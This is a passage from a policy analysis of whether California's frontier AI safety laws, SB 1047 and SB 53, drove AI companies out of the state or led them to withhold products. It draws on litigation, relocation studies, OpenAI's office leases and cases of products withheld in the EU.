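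The order singled out one state law, Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination, according to Axios's *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the act, and its claims included one under the dormant Commerce Clause, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. But when the Justice Department joined the suit in April 2026, it argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. By July the state had repealed the act, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), so the case was unlikely to settle how far a state's laws can reach beyond its borders.

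xAI has brought two other challenges, neither of them over a frontier safety law. One concerns a Californian law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data. A district court refused to block that law, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* describes the state's defence of the decision on appeal. The other is a First Amendment challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images. A judge declined to block the ban in September 2026, largely because xAI had waited until days before it took effect, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records, and xAI has appealed.

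No federal suit against SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act has been reported, and no court has decided whether a state can apply a frontier AI law to a developer's work in another state.

Congress could make the question irrelevant by overriding the state laws, as OpenAI preferred in its 2024 letter. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft that would do so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September would also override state AI laws, but it would let the federal government block unsafe models and would impose a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither draft had become law by early December 2026.

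## What companies did when faced with such laws

A company may leave a state even when moving brings no legal advantage, because its managers misread the statute, dislike the state's politics or already wanted to leave. What AI companies would have done under SB 1047 therefore can't be inferred from how far California's law reaches. Because Newsom vetoed the bill, the only evidence is forecasts made at the time and how companies behaved under other laws.

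### Two forecasts from 2024

Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a consultants' study dated 12 August, made the boldest forecast, that substantial portions of California's AI-related industries "will cease operations or will move out of state" because of SB 1047. The study named no client. The California Chamber of Commerce put it on its website and promoted it on 21 August, the day OpenAI wrote to Wiener. The chamber also led the business coalition against the bill, as it noted in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024).

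Encina argued that California had the most to lose, with 32 of the 50 most promising private AI companies, and that other states had their own technology centres and would cost less to move to than a foreign country. It added that start-ups couldn't tell whether the bill's $100 million threshold included salaries, data or earlier training runs, a concern it took from an Andreessen Horowitz interview. These points might give a company a reason to consider moving to Texas, but Encina said only that relocation "could be attractive". It did not survey companies, model their decisions or consider whether a company that moved would still have to comply.

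Encina conceded that the potential loss was difficult to quantify. Its figures described the size of California's industry, much of which wasn't AI. The 3,496 workplaces, 111,259 jobs and $24 billion in wages were totals for an entire industry code, which covers research in the physical, engineering and life sciences. Encina wrote that capital gains tax revenue grew 32 percent, from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion. The correct figure is 132 percent, and CalChamber repeated the error. Encina also cited one source that put Bay Area companies' share of American AI job postings at 59 percent and another that put all of California's share at 15 percent, without explaining the gap.

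The industry group Chamber of Progress warned in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that the bill would encourage technology companies to "flee the state" and take their tax revenue with them. It gave a more specific reason than Encina did. An earlier draft required developers to certify the safety of their models to a new state regulator under penalty of perjury, which carries up to four years in prison in California. The mid-August amendments removed that requirement before OpenAI sent its letter.

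### The privacy law as a precedent

Wiener cited the California Consumer Privacy Act as a counterexample. It passed in 2018 and took effect in January 2020. He didn't name anyone who had predicted that companies would leave because of it.

Some of the law's most prominent opponents objected on other grounds. Facebook, Google, Verizon, Comcast and AT&T each gave $200,000 to fight the ballot initiative that led to the law, according to Government Technology. After the Legislature passed its own version to head off the initiative, Google complained of "sweeping novel obligations" on businesses around the world, Fortune (2018) reported. In making that complaint, Google assumed that a company can't escape the law by being somewhere else. The industry group TechNet, responding to a study for the Attorney General, warned that the law could significantly harm the state's economy. The study put the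 initial cost of compliance at $55 billion, according to Fortune (2019).

The closest match to Wiener's account of the industry's argument is the name of the campaign that CalChamber sponsored against the initiative, the Committee to Protect California Jobs. But a company can cut jobs without leaving the state. These statements don't support Wiener's claim that the industry had made the same argument before, though he may have had others in mind.

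California lost a net 1,250 company headquarters between 2011 and 2021, or 2.3 percent of more than 53,000, according to *Are Company Headquarters Leaving California?* (Bohn, Neumark and colleagues, 2025), a Public Policy Institute of California brief that used a database of all business establishments. Departures rose from about 240 in 2011 to over 400 in 2021, while arrivals fell from almost 230 to just under 200. The state lost about 83,200 headquarters jobs through these moves, 3.6 percent of the total. Companies that moved their headquarters kept branches in California and did not seem to cut their other staff there any more than companies that stayed.

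Vranich and Ohanian (2022) reached a gloomier conclusion from a smaller count in *Why Company Headquarters Are Leaving California in Unprecedented Numbers*, published by the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. They relied on announcements and state filings, which miss many small firms, and did not count companies moving in. They counted 46 departures in 2018, 78 in 2019, 75 in 2020 and 153 in 2021. Eleven of the companies that left, including Oracle, Tesla and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, were among the country's thousand largest.

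Companies have continued to move their headquarters. The property firm CBRE studied 725 public announcements of such moves across the United States from 2018 to 2025 and found that the pace picked up again in 2025, according to GlobeSt (2026). Fox News reported that CBRE's figures showed a net loss of 163 headquarters for the San Francisco Bay Area. Wiener was right that no exodus followed the privacy law, if an exodus means a large share of the state's companies leaving. But departures did increase, and he could not have used these totals to show that the law played no part.

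### Why companies moved

The totals can't show that the law caused the increase either. Vranich and Ohanian's count hardly changed in 2020, the law's first year in force, and doubled in 2021, after the pandemic had made remote work normal. That timing suggests the pandemic caused the increase. But Vranich and Ohanian noted that companies often take one to three years to plan a move, so some that left in 2021 could have started planning soon after the Legislature passed the law. To isolate the law's effect, a researcher would have to compare companies that handled a lot of Californians' data with similar companies that didn't.

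Companies leaving California told CBRE that their reasons included high taxes, labour rules and the cost of living. Vranich and Ohanian added lawsuits and energy prices. The Hoover Institution reported that the chief executive of Aviatrix, a cloud networking company that moved to the Dallas area, blamed housing, because the young people he wanted to hire couldn't afford a home in Silicon Valley. Bohn and colleagues found that companies tended to go to states with lower taxes and less regulation. They also found that California's burden had barely changed over the decade while most other states had reduced theirs, so companies may have been responding to changes elsewhere.

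A company can also leave in protest at a law that hardly affects it. In July 2024 Elon Musk announced that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas. He called a new California law on schools and pupils' gender identity "the final straw". A month later he publicly supported SB 1047. The Real Deal (2025) lists both companies among those that have left.

These counts leave out any company whose founders would have chosen California but started in Austin instead. Bohn and colleagues provide a partial check because they also counted new headquarters. Companies opened 23,800 headquarters in California between 2011 and 2021 and closed 16,500. Both figures are far above the number that moved away, and neither shows a clear trend. In *Artificial Intelligence and California's Future*, Fan (2026) counted 33 of the top 50 private AI companies in the state, one more than Encina counted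 in 2024. The two counts may rank companies differently, but they give no sign that founders have begun to avoid California.

### OpenAI's offices

In October 2023, a month after Wiener released his outline of the bill, OpenAI leased two buildings from Uber in San Francisco's Mission Bay district. It was the city's largest office lease since 2018, according to Fortune (2023).

On the day OpenAI sent its letter to Wiener, Bloomberg reported that the company had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty over California regulation. The report, which NDTV published as *OpenAI Says California's Controversial AI Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (2024), relied on one unnamed person familiar with the company's property plans. It is the only direct evidence that SB 1047 affected where an AI company put its staff.

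Any pause was short. By 23 September OpenAI had agreed to lease a third building in Mission Bay, after negotiating since earlier that year, according to CoStar News' *OpenAI ramps up San Francisco expansion with latest full-building lease* (2024). The Legislature had already passed SB 1047, and Newsom did not veto it until six days later, so OpenAI committed to 315,000 square feet while the bill could still have become law. It may have expected a veto. It also needed the space, because its headcount had more than doubled that year and staff had to come in at least three days a week.

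OpenAI took more space in California in early 2026, after SB 53 came into force. *OpenAI surges past 1M sf of offices in SF* (Malone Méndez, 2026) reported that its offices in San Francisco alone exceeded one million square feet. It had also signed for a campus in Mountain View, and The Real Deal (2026) reported a further lease in Richmond, across the bay.

| Reported | Place | Square feet | State of the law |
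|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Two Uber buildings, San Francisco | 486,600 | Outline of SB 1047 published |
| September 2024 | Former Old Navy headquarters, San Francisco | 315,000 | SB 1047 awaiting Newsom's decision |
| February–March 2026 | Offices in Mountain View | 439,000 or 450,000 (reports differ) | SB 53 in force |
| March 2026 | Former Dropbox headquarters, San Francisco | About 280,000 | SB 53 in force |
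| March 2026 | Industrial building in Richmond | 202,400 | SB 53 in force |

A lease shows where a company expects people to work, but not where it will train its models or whether it will offer all of them to Californians.

OpenAI reportedly discussed leaving in 2025, for a reason unrelated to AI safety law. The Attorneys General of California and Delaware were examining its plan to restructure its for-profit business, which a nonprofit controlled, and about $19 billion of investment depended on the outcome. According to SFist (2025), the Wall Street Journal reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that executives had discussed moving out of California as a "last-ditch" option. OpenAI denied the report and said it had "no plans to leave", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025).

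Moving might not have helped, because California's charity law covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, much as Wiener said SB 1047 covered out-of-state developers. If the Journal's sources were right, executives considered leaving anyway, a possibility Wiener's legal answer doesn't address.

OpenAI and the state settled the matter in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October. OpenAI agreed to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the new for-profit company in California, subject to their directors' legal duties, and to give at least 21 days' notice before either moved out of the state. The agreement also recorded that OpenAI could now expand in California. The 2026 leases followed both this agreement and a new safety law, so they can't show what OpenAI thought of the law alone.

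### Withholding products in Europe

Companies have more often withheld products than moved, and the clearest examples come from the European Union. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act and would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. By September 2024 the company had an office in Dublin.

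In the case Lofgren had cited, Meta did withhold its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. When it released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, the licence denied the multimodal versions to people living in the EU and companies based there. Anyone could still copy the files, but companies based in the EU had no legal right to use them. A developer could have written a similar clause for California. Even if Mowshowitz was right that nobody can stop an open model from spreading, a licence can keep law-abiding companies in one place from using it.

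Apple announced in June 2024 that it would delay its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, arguing that the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, would force it to open its products to rivals in ways that put users' privacy and security at risk. It released the features there in spring 2025. OpenAI also excluded the EU when it launched Sora, its video generator, in December 2024, and released it there about two months later.

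These cases make Lofgren's fear more plausible than Wiener suggested. The EU has about 450 million people and California about 39 million, so a company that can withhold a product from Europeans could also withhold one from Californians. However, the companies kept selling their main products in Europe, and the law in Apple's case dealt with competition, not testing for catastrophic risk.

Withholding a single model would also have helped developers less under SB 1047, because a developer in San Francisco would still have had to comply with the bill. Under Wiener's reading, even a developer in Texas would have had to give up all its business in California to avoid the bill, including sales to start-ups that build products on its models.

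### Conduct under SB 53

SB 53 is the closest thing to a test of SB 1047, but it requires much less. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. They don't have to hire an auditor or build a shutdown capability, and the state can't forbid a release because the risk is unreasonable. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed $10 million for a first violation involving a $100 million training run. A company that would have left California because of SB 1047 might easily accept SB 53.

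OpenAI had changed its approach by the time the Legislature was considering the new bill. On 11 August 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Lehane, wrote to Newsom about letting companies use federal and international safety frameworks to comply with state law. He began the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), by thanking the Governor for his "robust support" for the technology sector. A year earlier, Kwon had warned Wiener that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state.

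Anthropic, which supported SB 53, published its compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. Earlier that year, it had agreed to add 100,000 square feet to its San Francisco headquarters, according to McCarthy Cook's *Sierra Inks San Francisco’s Largest Office Lease of 2025* (2025).

Employment figures are relevant to Kwon's prediction about engineers. The Bay Area added more than 20,000 AI jobs in a year, according to CBRE's *Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (August 2026). The region had nearly 99,000 workers with AI skills, compared with nearly 68,000 in the New York area. Its total technology workforce had shrunk by 6 percent since 2022, so some of the new AI jobs may have gone to local workers from other parts of the industry.
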